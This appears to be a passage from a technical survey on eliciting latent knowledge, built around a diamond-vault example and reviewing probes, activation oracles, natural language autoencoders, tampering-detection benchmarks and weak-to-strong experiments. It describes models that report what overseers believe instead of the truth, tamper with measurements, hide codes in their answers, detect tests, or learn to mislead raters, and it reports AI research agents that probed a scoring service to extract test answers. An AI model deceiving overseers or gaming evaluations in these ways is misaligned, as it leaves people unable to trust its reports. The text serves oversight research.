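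However, it is sometimes settled what people will believe before it is settled what is true. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the theft has not happened yet. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. This is the "either" rule from the vault example, which gives the wrong answer on every C case.

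One could also penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on details of its predictor, such as which two variables must be equal for a diamond to be present, so it would produce nonsense if attached to another. A simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of the right predictor and producing nonsense when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics with many atoms but few laws would be.

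### Checking answers against each other

Each penalty described so far applies to one case at a time. Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across cases and penalize patterns that make no sense.

Suppose some plans include a harmless-looking step, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. Of these plans, 49% corrupt the camera and 1% really stop the robber, so the diamond looks safe in about 50% of them. The predictor's probabilities match these rates. A person who does not understand the step gives each of the two outcomes a 1% chance in advance, and so considers them equally likely after seeing the diamond.

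| Reported among these plans | Truth rule | Belief rule |
|---|---|---|
| camera corrupted | 49% | 25% |
| robber stopped | 1% | 25% |
| both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
| both, as reported | 0.5% | almost never |

Under the belief rule, each explanation makes the other unnecessary, so the two almost never occur together in the reporter's answers. The developers can look for this negative correlation without knowing which plans corrupted the camera.

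A reporter could pass the check by finding out where people's expectations are wrong and adjusting the belief rule's answers until the suspicious correlations disappeared. Running the predictor on many plans to find these errors would take a lot of computation, but a model twice as large as the human model might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, this would still take much less computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check may give the truth rule a large advantage.

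### The 2022 prize results

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win by overcoming every counterexample published so far, and the center then found new counterexamples to the winning approaches.

The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI that guesses the predictor's *activations*, the numbers the predictor computes on the way to its prediction. Unlike the belief rule, the truth rule distinguishes A cases from C cases, so its answers should help the second AI more.

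Rewarding varied answers would not work, because a reporter could use the activations as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Rewarding usefulness is harder to exploit, but a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words or in its answers to questions where people have no opinion. Developers can restrict the wording and require consistent answers, but the video still leaves some facts unsettled, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera or, to take an extreme example, what is happening on the far side of the moon. The reporter might therefore use even its answer about tampering to carry a code.

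Other proposals tried to detect a simulator by its contents. A simulator must contain something like a model of human reasoning, so developers could test whether a few changes turn the reporter into a good predictor of human behavior, and penalize it if they do. The Alignment Research Center replied with a *deliberately obfuscated simulator*. Cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so that it gives the same outputs but its code reveals nothing else. A simulator scrambled this way would be hard to turn into a predictor of human behavior. If simulation is much simpler than translation to begin with, even the scrambled simulator may be simpler than a translator.

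Several other ideas won prizes:

| Proposal | Why it might favor the truth rule | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize sudden changes in the answers | If a robber puts up a fake screen faster and faster, at some speed it falls between two camera frames, and the belief rule's answer jumps from "no" to "yes" | The predictor may store facts as sentences, so that inserting "not" is a small change in its state but a large one in the world |
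| Train reporters for a series of gradually larger predictors | A translator for the first predictor may need only small updates after that | The predictor may acquire a second way of modeling the world, and simulating people may be the easiest way to cover it |
| Change the predictor's state just enough to reverse one answer, then check the other answers | Moving the diamond should also change whatever depends on its location | The reporter can read the change as a coded instruction and simulate a person who imagines that the diamond has moved |
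| Compress the predictor's state, keeping only what the questions need | Without the video, the reporter cannot work out what people would believe | The shortest summary may describe the world as people would imagine it after seeing the video |

These counterexamples are mostly cases where translation is much more complex than simulation. They show that no regularizer proposed so far guarantees the truth rule. A regularizer could still work well on a model whose concepts are close to ours.

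### Activations as additional data

The impossibility theorem covers only training that depends on behavior, so developers might still make progress by treating activations as additional data. Activations could distinguish two models that give the same answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods based on the model's internals to provide feedback in training.

The simplest method is a *linear probe*. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Developers choose the weights that best reproduce a set of labels. Because a probe does so little computation, its success shows that the information was present in the activations in a simple form.

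If the labels cover only A and B, however, the identification problem returns. Suppose two of the activations matter. T is 1 if the diamond is present and −1 if it is absent, and S is 1 if the camera shows the diamond and −1 if it does not. The probe's score is

w₁T + w₂S + b.

On A the score is w₁ + w₂ + b, and on B it is −w₁ − w₂ + b. The labels require the first to be positive and the second to be negative, which holds whenever w₁ + w₂ is larger than the size of b. All four surviving rules can meet this condition:

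| w₁ | w₂ | b | Score on C | Score on D | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | truth |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | belief |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | both |

Developers usually penalize large weights, which settles the choice for an irrelevant reason. Suppose the network stores S as 2 or −2 instead of 1 or −1. The probe can then reach the same score with smaller weights by relying mainly on S. It learns a weight on S twice as large as the weight on T, so the camera contributes four times as much to the score as the diamond. Unless b is large, the probe follows the belief rule. A predictor trained to forecast what the camera will show could easily store S at this larger scale.

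### Searching without labels

*Contrast-consistent search* tries to avoid the overseer's mistakes by using no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each question, the method gives the language model two texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and records the activations for each. A probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. If these probabilities are p₊ and p₋, training minimizes

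(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Before training, the method also subtracts the average activations of the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting whether a text ends in "yes" or "no".

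Many features besides truth satisfy these constraints. On a C case, a probe that follows the truth rule gives p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, while one that follows the belief rule gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0. Both have zero loss. Any of the sixteen yes/no rules for the vault would also have zero loss if the activations encoded it. The subtraction is meant to remove "always yes" and "always no", which leaves fourteen. Each remaining rule's opposite is also among the fourteen, so developers also need at least one known answer to tell "true" from "false".

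Labels on A and B leave only four rules, so these constraints alone exclude fewer rules than ordinary training does. The method may still help if few of the rules correspond to prominent features of the activations. If the search returned only a truth feature and a belief feature, one correctly labeled C case would be enough to choose between them.

### Models trained to explain activations

Developers must train a new probe for each question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. Each *activation oracle* is a copy of the model under study that they trained further. Its prompt contains a question and placeholder words, and the researchers add the activations recorded from the model under study to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders.

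The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded activations. It was then tested on models with secrets. Some of these models hinted at a word they had learned never to state. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On three of four such tests, the oracle matched or beat every earlier method, including those based only on questioning the model.

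This is evidence that an oracle can report information that is not in the text, which a belief-rule reporter for someone reading that text could not do. But the researchers had planted the secrets and kept them simple, and Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle often gives wrong answers without expressing doubt.

One of the yes/no training questions was "Is this statement true?" If people can check every statement used with this question, the labels fit two oracles: one that reports whether the model represents the statement as true, and one that reports whether people would accept it. Training on many other kinds of question may make the first more likely, but no label in the set rules out the second.

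Oracles are already hard to evaluate because of a related problem called *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that text alone. In the vault, the oracle would reconstruct the picture and report what it shows, which is the belief rule. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to discourage this through their choice of questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part while giving the oracle activations only from the first. Another language model wrote the questions so that the answers could not be inferred from the text of the first part.

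With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but it still often invented details. Asking the same question ten times helped. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, but when at least eight of the ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right. Only about a fifth of the questions had that much agreement. Repetition filters out random guesses, but an oracle that had learned the belief rule would give the same wrong answer about a C case all ten times.

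An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and studies oracles that have lost this ability for particular concepts.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, whose main training needs no labels from an overseer. One network describes a set of activations in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the first network when the second succeeds, so the description has to contain enough information to identify the activations.

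The description does not have to be true. If the first network wrote "egg" wherever the activations represented a diamond, and the second had learned the same code, they could rebuild the activations perfectly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They point out that the descriptions stay readable because the describing network is first trained, in a separate stage, to imitate summaries written by the language model Claude, and is later penalized for moving too far from that style. Those summaries describe the text that came before the activations, so they start from what a reader could see.

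The network's descriptions depend heavily on this first stage, and good reconstruction is poor evidence that they are accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when researchers replaced the summaries with implausible statements, the resulting network rebuilt the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from an earlier decoder, whose descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, even though linear probes were better at classifying those activations.

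Interventions provide a better check. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a description indicated that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the activations influence the choice of word. Šekrst and Geld note that establishing what a state represents is harder. A state described as "the model believes this is a test" might instead track how artificial the prompt looks, and most experiments would give the same result either way. "The diamond is present" and "the camera shows the diamond" are just as hard to tell apart in A and B cases.

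Researchers can also check descriptions of a model's activations against facts they know independently. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages, and tests whether the descriptions reveal the writer's native language even when the model does not name it when asked. Such a test requires known answers, so it cannot directly measure how accurate the descriptions are about tampering that nobody has detected.

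### What the Alignment Research Center works on now

The deliberately obfuscated simulator is also a problem for methods that read a finished network, because in the worst case its weights could be too scrambled to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's response is to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the center's current work, describes a larger plan in which this record would help a separate program estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate.

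The program must be *mechanistic*, which the group explains informally as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. This rules out the missing-at-random assumption that would have given the vault's model an accuracy of 100%. The account illustrates the difference by scoring each number below 2³⁰ as 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose that, of 1,000 numbers checked, 600 score 1 and 400 score −1. An ordinary sample average gives 0.2 for the whole range. A mechanistic estimate assumes that the unchecked scores balance out, so it divides the checked scores' sum of 200 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.0000002.

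This estimate also assumes that the scores are balanced and unrelated to each other. The group hopes that whenever such an assumption fails, there is a structural reason that someone could find and add to the calculation. So far, it has a method that is more efficient on average than sampling for simple networks with random weights and random inputs. It does not yet have a good way to describe the structure that training creates, or to use that structure once someone points it out.

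*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the part of the plan closest to the vault example. It means understanding why a model's results normally look good, then noticing when they look good for a different reason, such as a hacked camera. This would separate A from C without any labeled C cases. The researcher who wrote the account could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at the center could, and the group has mostly set it aside for now.

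## Testing which rule trained models have learned

The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues does not establish how often training produces the belief rule. Researchers can study this with tasks whose answers they know. They train a model only on cases where the truth rule and the belief rule agree, or on labels that contain mistakes, and then test it on held-out cases where the two rules disagree.

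### Designing the test

For the vault, researchers would train on A and B cases and test on C and D. An ordinary mix of test cases would be a poor choice, because a model that follows the belief rule would get 90% of them right. Researchers would need D cases as well as C cases, because the "both" rule also gives the right answer on C cases.

A model that gets C cases wrong may follow the belief rule, or it may be unable to detect that the diamond is gone. To check whether it can detect this, researchers train a second copy of the model on correct labels for all four kinds of case. If that copy also fails on new C cases, the first copy's failure is no evidence about which rule it learned.

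The second copy also supplies the ceiling in a common measure, the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and a student trained on the supervisor's labels reaches 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. This figure does not reveal how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copied. Two students could reach 80% on the same 100 yes/no questions in different ways:

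| | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the supervisor is right (70 questions) | 70 | 60 |
| Right answers where the supervisor is wrong (30 questions) | 10 | 20 |
| Supervisor's mistakes copied | 20 | 10 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 90% | 70% |

Student 1 is much closer to the belief rule, so a study should report copied mistakes as well as accuracy.

Many studies use *AUROC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the test contains only cases where the two rules disagree, an AUROC near 0 means that the model reliably follows the wrong rule, "report what overseers believe".

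Passing such a test is evidence only about the kinds of cases it includes. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that when models can detect signs of being tested, behavioral tests can only narrow a model down to a class of models that behave alike when tested.

### Models with planted errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose mistakes they knew in advance. They created 96 models by finetuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions. The training label was the true answer when a prompt mentioned Alice, but followed a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

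The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. From Alice's questions, a probe could learn to report either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, but these two answers differ on Bob's questions.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The share varied by subject, from 40% on science questions to 92% on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. This range excludes the question sets on capital cities and authors, where the gap was too small for the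 share to mean much.

The rule a probe learned also depended on which layer of the network it used. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth even in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as it did at the best layer. This method requires no labels for Bob's prompts.

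Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth feature without labels, recovered 54% of the gap when it used Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it used every question, including Bob's. The method's main theoretical appeal is that it can learn from cases nobody can label, but including those cases here made it perform worse.

The researchers also tried to flag Bob's answers without using any examples of them. They recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs across the layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The detector could partly be reacting to the name in the prompt, but it did worse on the three question sets where the model behaved much the same for both names, which suggests that it was not reacting to the name alone.

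These results are encouraging, but the setting is easier than the vault example. Every model had been trained to give correct answers for Alice, which favored computing those answers. A probe that found "what Alice would say" would also score exactly as well as one that found the truth. When no person understands the tampering, developers have no one who can supply the training labels.

### Detecting faked measurements

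In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault story into short computer programs. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, runs some actions by a robber and a protector, and takes three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one case where the measurements are faked, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness, while other code makes the vault report a diamond's shine and print "Diamond".

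The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 2,000 of the untrusted programs the diamond is gone and all three measurements are wrong. A detector has access to the measurements but not to the truth. Its score is the probability that it rates a real diamond above a faked one.

One technique uses failed tampering. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another does not, something has probably interfered, and researchers can tell this without looking inside the vault. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements looked good. This works if successful tampering leaves the same traces in the network as failed tampering. It also requires some tampering attempts to fail, because otherwise there would be no inconsistent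 cases to train on.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a detector trained on the truth. A second dataset contains stories about an AI that must reach a profit target but may fool the auditors instead. The probe for botched tampering did best there but was far from perfect. Some detectors trained only on trusted stories scored well below chance, which means they tended to rate fakes above genuine successes. On a third dataset, about whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no technique closed much of the gap.

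Roger and colleagues consider the vault programs their least realistic dataset, and the techniques may be relying on patterns in the templates that generated the programs. The researchers also added the tampering by hand. A model that had learned to tamper because training rewarded it might represent the tampering differently.

### Students trained by weaker supervisors

In the first two studies, the probes and detectors could learn from some correctly labeled cases. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model only on those labels. The small model stands in for a human overseer of a more capable system. Only the belief rule, "answer as the supervisor would", fits these labels perfectly.

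The strong students nevertheless beat their supervisors almost everywhere, by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

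Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, greatly improved results on the language questions. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Students trained without this term copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which a fully truthful student could not do. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. When the gap in size between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose early and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the recovery on language questions, but finding that moment requires the true answers.

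Large models may find human overseers easier to copy than small language models, because they learn from so much human writing. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from around 80% to 4.6% with it. This is the paper's most worrying result for anyone who hopes capable models will ignore their overseers' mistakes, although in practice a model would have to predict the verdict itself.

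The language models' training data probably also included human writing on many of the test topics, which would make the right answers easier to elicit. An experiment with images avoided this problem by using a student vision model that had never trained on image labels. The supervisor labeled 56.6% of images correctly, and the student trained on those labels reached 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

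The chatbot task is the closest to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues measured only how well the student predicted preferences, and did not train an assistant against those predictions. Doing so can make matters worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that feedback training can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate, as *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) notes. Similarly, in the debate experiments described earlier, a model rewarded by a weak judge learned to exploit that judge. In both cases, training pushed models toward whatever the evaluator accepted. A model can respond to that pressure by becoming persuasive without always following the belief rule.

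### Why a model can depart from its labels

A student model can outperform its supervisor even though copying the supervisor would fit the labels better. One reason is that a pretrained model may start with a strong bias toward the truth rule, which a limited number of wrong labels does not overcome.

Suppose a model starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the truth rule, because it already represents where the diamond is, and that the labels match whichever rule generated them 95% of the time. Labels on A and B cases leave the odds unchanged. A C case labeled "yes" is 19 times as probable under the belief rule as under the truth rule. Two such cases cut the odds to about 3 to 1, and a third shifts them to about 7 to 1 in favor of the belief rule.

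Burns and colleagues expect network training to give the same result with unlimited labels, although it does not literally perform this calculation. A student that simply fits those labels should copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Their students saw limited data only a few times, but the fall in accuracy during training suggests that some were already starting to copy their supervisors.

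*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory for how a student can outperform its weaker teacher: the student can represent more than the teacher, it trains under a stronger penalty, or its training stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper's own analysis of linear regression adds a fourth factor, the number of inputs the teacher labels, which still matters when the student can represent more than the teacher.

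The structure of the mistakes matters too. Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment on science questions in which they controlled it:

- When the supervisor used only some of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake, the student barely improved on it.
- When the researchers made the same number of mistakes by flipping labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
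- When they added random flips to the labels of the reproducible supervisor, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

The last of these mixtures resembles an overseer who believes the camera and occasionally presses the wrong button. Training removes the accidental errors but not the errors that come from believing the camera, so a student can be more accurate than its labels while following the rule "report what overseers believe" exactly.

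*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) has a similar theoretical result for linear regression. The student copies the teacher's errors one for one in the part of the problem it learns and filters them out elsewhere. If the teacher has a blind spot, such as C cases, the student may discard something it could have learned so that it matches the teacher.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theories in which the student improves on the teacher because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. Others express the gain as an inequality, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives as

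student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where the misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels. With a teacher's error of 0.30, a misfit of 0.12 and an ε of 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. But a student can also disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes, and then ε has to be large enough to cancel the apparent gain. A developer can measure the misfit without true answers, but cannot conclude from it alone that the student has improved.

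Developers who can choose between overseers should therefore consider more than their accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves for a simple class of students that the best supervisor depends on which errors a particular student passes on. Using this result to choose a supervisor requires some correct labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and data with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the cases where it is most confident. That could remove mistakes the student makes with low confidence. But in the vault example, a model that had learned the belief rule would be as confident on C cases as on A cases, so retraining would reinforce that rule.

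### AI agents searching for better methods

More recent work has recovered much more of the gap, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the student had 4 billion parameters and the supervisor had half a billion. The task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

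Each time the agents submitted predictions, they received a score computed from the true answers, and they could submit as often as they liked. On a yes/no question, changing one answer and checking whether the score rises reveals the right answer. The agents worked this out and used it on the test examples they were least sure about. They also trained with many random starting points and kept the best. Even without such tricks, choosing between methods by their scores uses information about where the supervisor is wrong, and the owners of the vault would not have that information.

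The best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions that were not used in the search, so the gain didn't come only from fitting one test set. Another method, which recovered 78% on the chat task, resembles the technique for estimating raters' error rates described earlier. It estimates how the supervisor's reliability varies from case to case and combines the supervisor's verdict with the strong model's own judgment. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the improvement was half a point, which could have been due to chance. They think the strong model's own judgments gave too weak a signal in that setting, perhaps because they had asked for them in too simple a way.

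### From easy cases to hard ones

Developers can avoid the overseer's mistakes by training only on cases that are easy enough to label correctly. Hase et al. (2024) and Sun et al. (2024) pursue this approach, called *easy-to-hard generalization*. Canavan and colleagues describe the hope behind it as getting accurate answers on hard tasks from good labels on easy ones. They also cite a 2025 paper in which probes trained on simple statements generalized to harder multiple-choice questions.

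Burns and colleagues tested the idea on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings. Models trained on easy puzzles did well on average across the test set, but on the hardest puzzles, rated above 2,000, they did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language questions, models trained on harder examples were generally more accurate than models trained on the same number of easy ones, even though every label was correct.

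A hard puzzle also differs from a C case because, although the person who writes the labels may be unable to solve it, there is no particular wrong answer that they would confidently believe. A model can therefore get better at hard puzzles without having to choose between reporting the truth and reporting what that person believes. The study with Alice and Bob is more informative here because it tested probes on harder questions and systematic falsehoods at the same time.

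### Getting answers without any labels

A model cannot copy an overseer's mistakes from labels it never receives. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model produce its own training labels. Their method searches for a set of labels with a high value of

α × predictability − inconsistencies,

where α sets the balance between the two. Predictability measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others. Inconsistencies are violations of simple rules, such as two different answers to the same problem both counting as correct. Without these rules, the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The search starts from a few random labels, often eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it does not get stuck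 on a poor set early on.

Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones, both on grade-school mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions. The result on misconceptions is directly relevant to the two rules, since popular belief and the truth differ on many of those questions. The most coherent labeling the method found was close to the truth. However, people have written at length to correct many common misconceptions, and the pretraining data may include those corrections.

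The method also worked on a task that people find hard. It judged which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while five human annotators had an estimated accuracy of 60%. So a model can be accurate on a task where training on human labels would have helped little.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why such methods can work. Choosing the labels with the highest joint probability under a pretrained model is like choosing the shortest description, where the model determines the length of each description. Coherence therefore acts as a regularizer, and the method finds the truth only if the true labels are more probable under the model than their rivals. The belief rule is a serious rival because, in the vault example, labels that report what the camera shows are perfectly consistent, and a model that can read the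 picture could predict all of them.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues demonstrated this dependence with a task designed to be impossible. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, then asked the model to pick the better poem. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentions of the sun.

### Three stress tests

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test questions are too favorable to methods that use easy labels or no labels, because the truth is often the most prominent feature, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested prompting methods and linear probes on two versions of the language model Llama 3.1.

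In the first test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a line to each prompt saying that a professor endorsed one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This endorsement served as an instrument, like the randomly played recording in the vault. It reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to a random solution, and within 2 points when they changed a random solution's tense. The professor's opinion was probably the most prominent of these features to the model.

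The methods can also find another feature instead of truth. One dataset labels political statements separately for accuracy and for whether they lean left. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, except for a group of methods that combined many probes. In a dataset of online comments, nearly every method's answers matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The wording of the question had little effect on which feature the methods found.

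The second test, on rare failures, was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were almost all safe. When 99% or 100% were safe, only one method, a probe trained on simple comparisons of numbers, had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller. The probe never used the unlabeled examples, so they could not distort its results.

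The vault has a similar imbalance, since C cases are only 8% of uses and could be far rarer in practice. But imbalance does not always hurt performance. On mathematics problems, two of the unsupervised probing methods did as well as usual, or better, when every training example was an incorrect solution, but much worse when every example was correct.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combined many probes in the hope that at least some tracked the truth, and the other mixed training on easy labels with unsupervised training. Both helped in some settings, but neither was reliable. The study did not include methods that retrain the whole model or use a confidence term like the one in the weak-to-strong experiments, which might do better. If they do not, developers may have no warning of a failure, because the methods are most useful where nobody has the true answers needed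 to measure a drop in accuracy like the one the professor caused.

The third test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50% would mean that a method was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method without full supervision stayed below 60% on this measure. Owners who used such scores to decide when to send someone to open the vault would often get a confident answer when the model had no basis for one.

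## Choosing what to do when several rules remain

The owners of the vault must decide whether to rely on a model's reports even if no test has shown which rule it follows. They could pick the simplest rule that fits the data and act as if the model follows it. Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and asks whether choosing one for its simplicity leads to better decisions. The owners could instead consider every rule that fits the data and look for an action that does reasonably well whichever one the model follows.

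Suppose a missed theft causes a loss of 10, and C cases, where the diamond is gone but the camera shows it, make up 8% of uses. Someone can open the vault in any one case, which adds a loss of 0.3 but prevents the loss of 10. False alarms on D cases add no loss. The truth rule and the "both" rule lead to the same losses because they differ only on D. The belief rule and the "either" rule also lead to the same losses, so we only have to compare the truth rule with the belief rule.

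Trusting every report gives an average loss per case of zero under the truth rule and 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 under the belief rule. Inspecting every case gives a loss of 0.3 per case under both rules.

Sometimes the surviving rules all favor the same action. If an inspection cost 1, trusting the reports would be cheaper under either rule, and the owners would not need to know which one the model follows. Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, recommends studying the ranking of policies directly for this reason. His example is an American experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or large classes, though some later switched. The data give only bounds on the effect of class size. With some further assumptions, they still show that smaller classes for everyone would raise test scores, but they don't show whether moving teachers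 toward poorer pupils would raise scores at the top of the distribution.

### Three criteria

With inspections at 0.3, the two rules favor different actions. Manski points out that no action can then be called optimal, only reasonable by some criterion. Three are prominent:

- *Expected loss*: give each rule a probability, and choose the action with the lowest average loss.
- *Worst-case loss*: choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. Economists, who usually count gains, call this maximin.
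- *Minimax regret*: an action's regret under a rule is its loss minus the loss of the best action for that rule. Choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

If the belief rule has probability p, the expected loss from trusting the reports is 0.8p. This is less than 0.3 when p is below 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so an owner who thinks the belief rule is less likely than that should trust the reports.

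The largest loss is 0.8 for trusting and 0.3 for inspecting, so inspecting every case is the best choice under the worst-case criterion. Inspecting only a share f of cases would not help, because the loss under the belief rule would then be 0.3f + 0.8(1 − f) = 0.8 − 0.5f, which is lowest when f is 1.

For minimax regret, the best action costs 0 under the truth rule (trust) and 0.3 under the belief rule (inspect). Inspecting a share f therefore has a regret of 0.3f under the truth rule and 0.8 − 0.5f − 0.3 = 0.5(1 − f) under the belief rule. The first rises with f and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

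0.3f = 0.5(1 − f), which gives f = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

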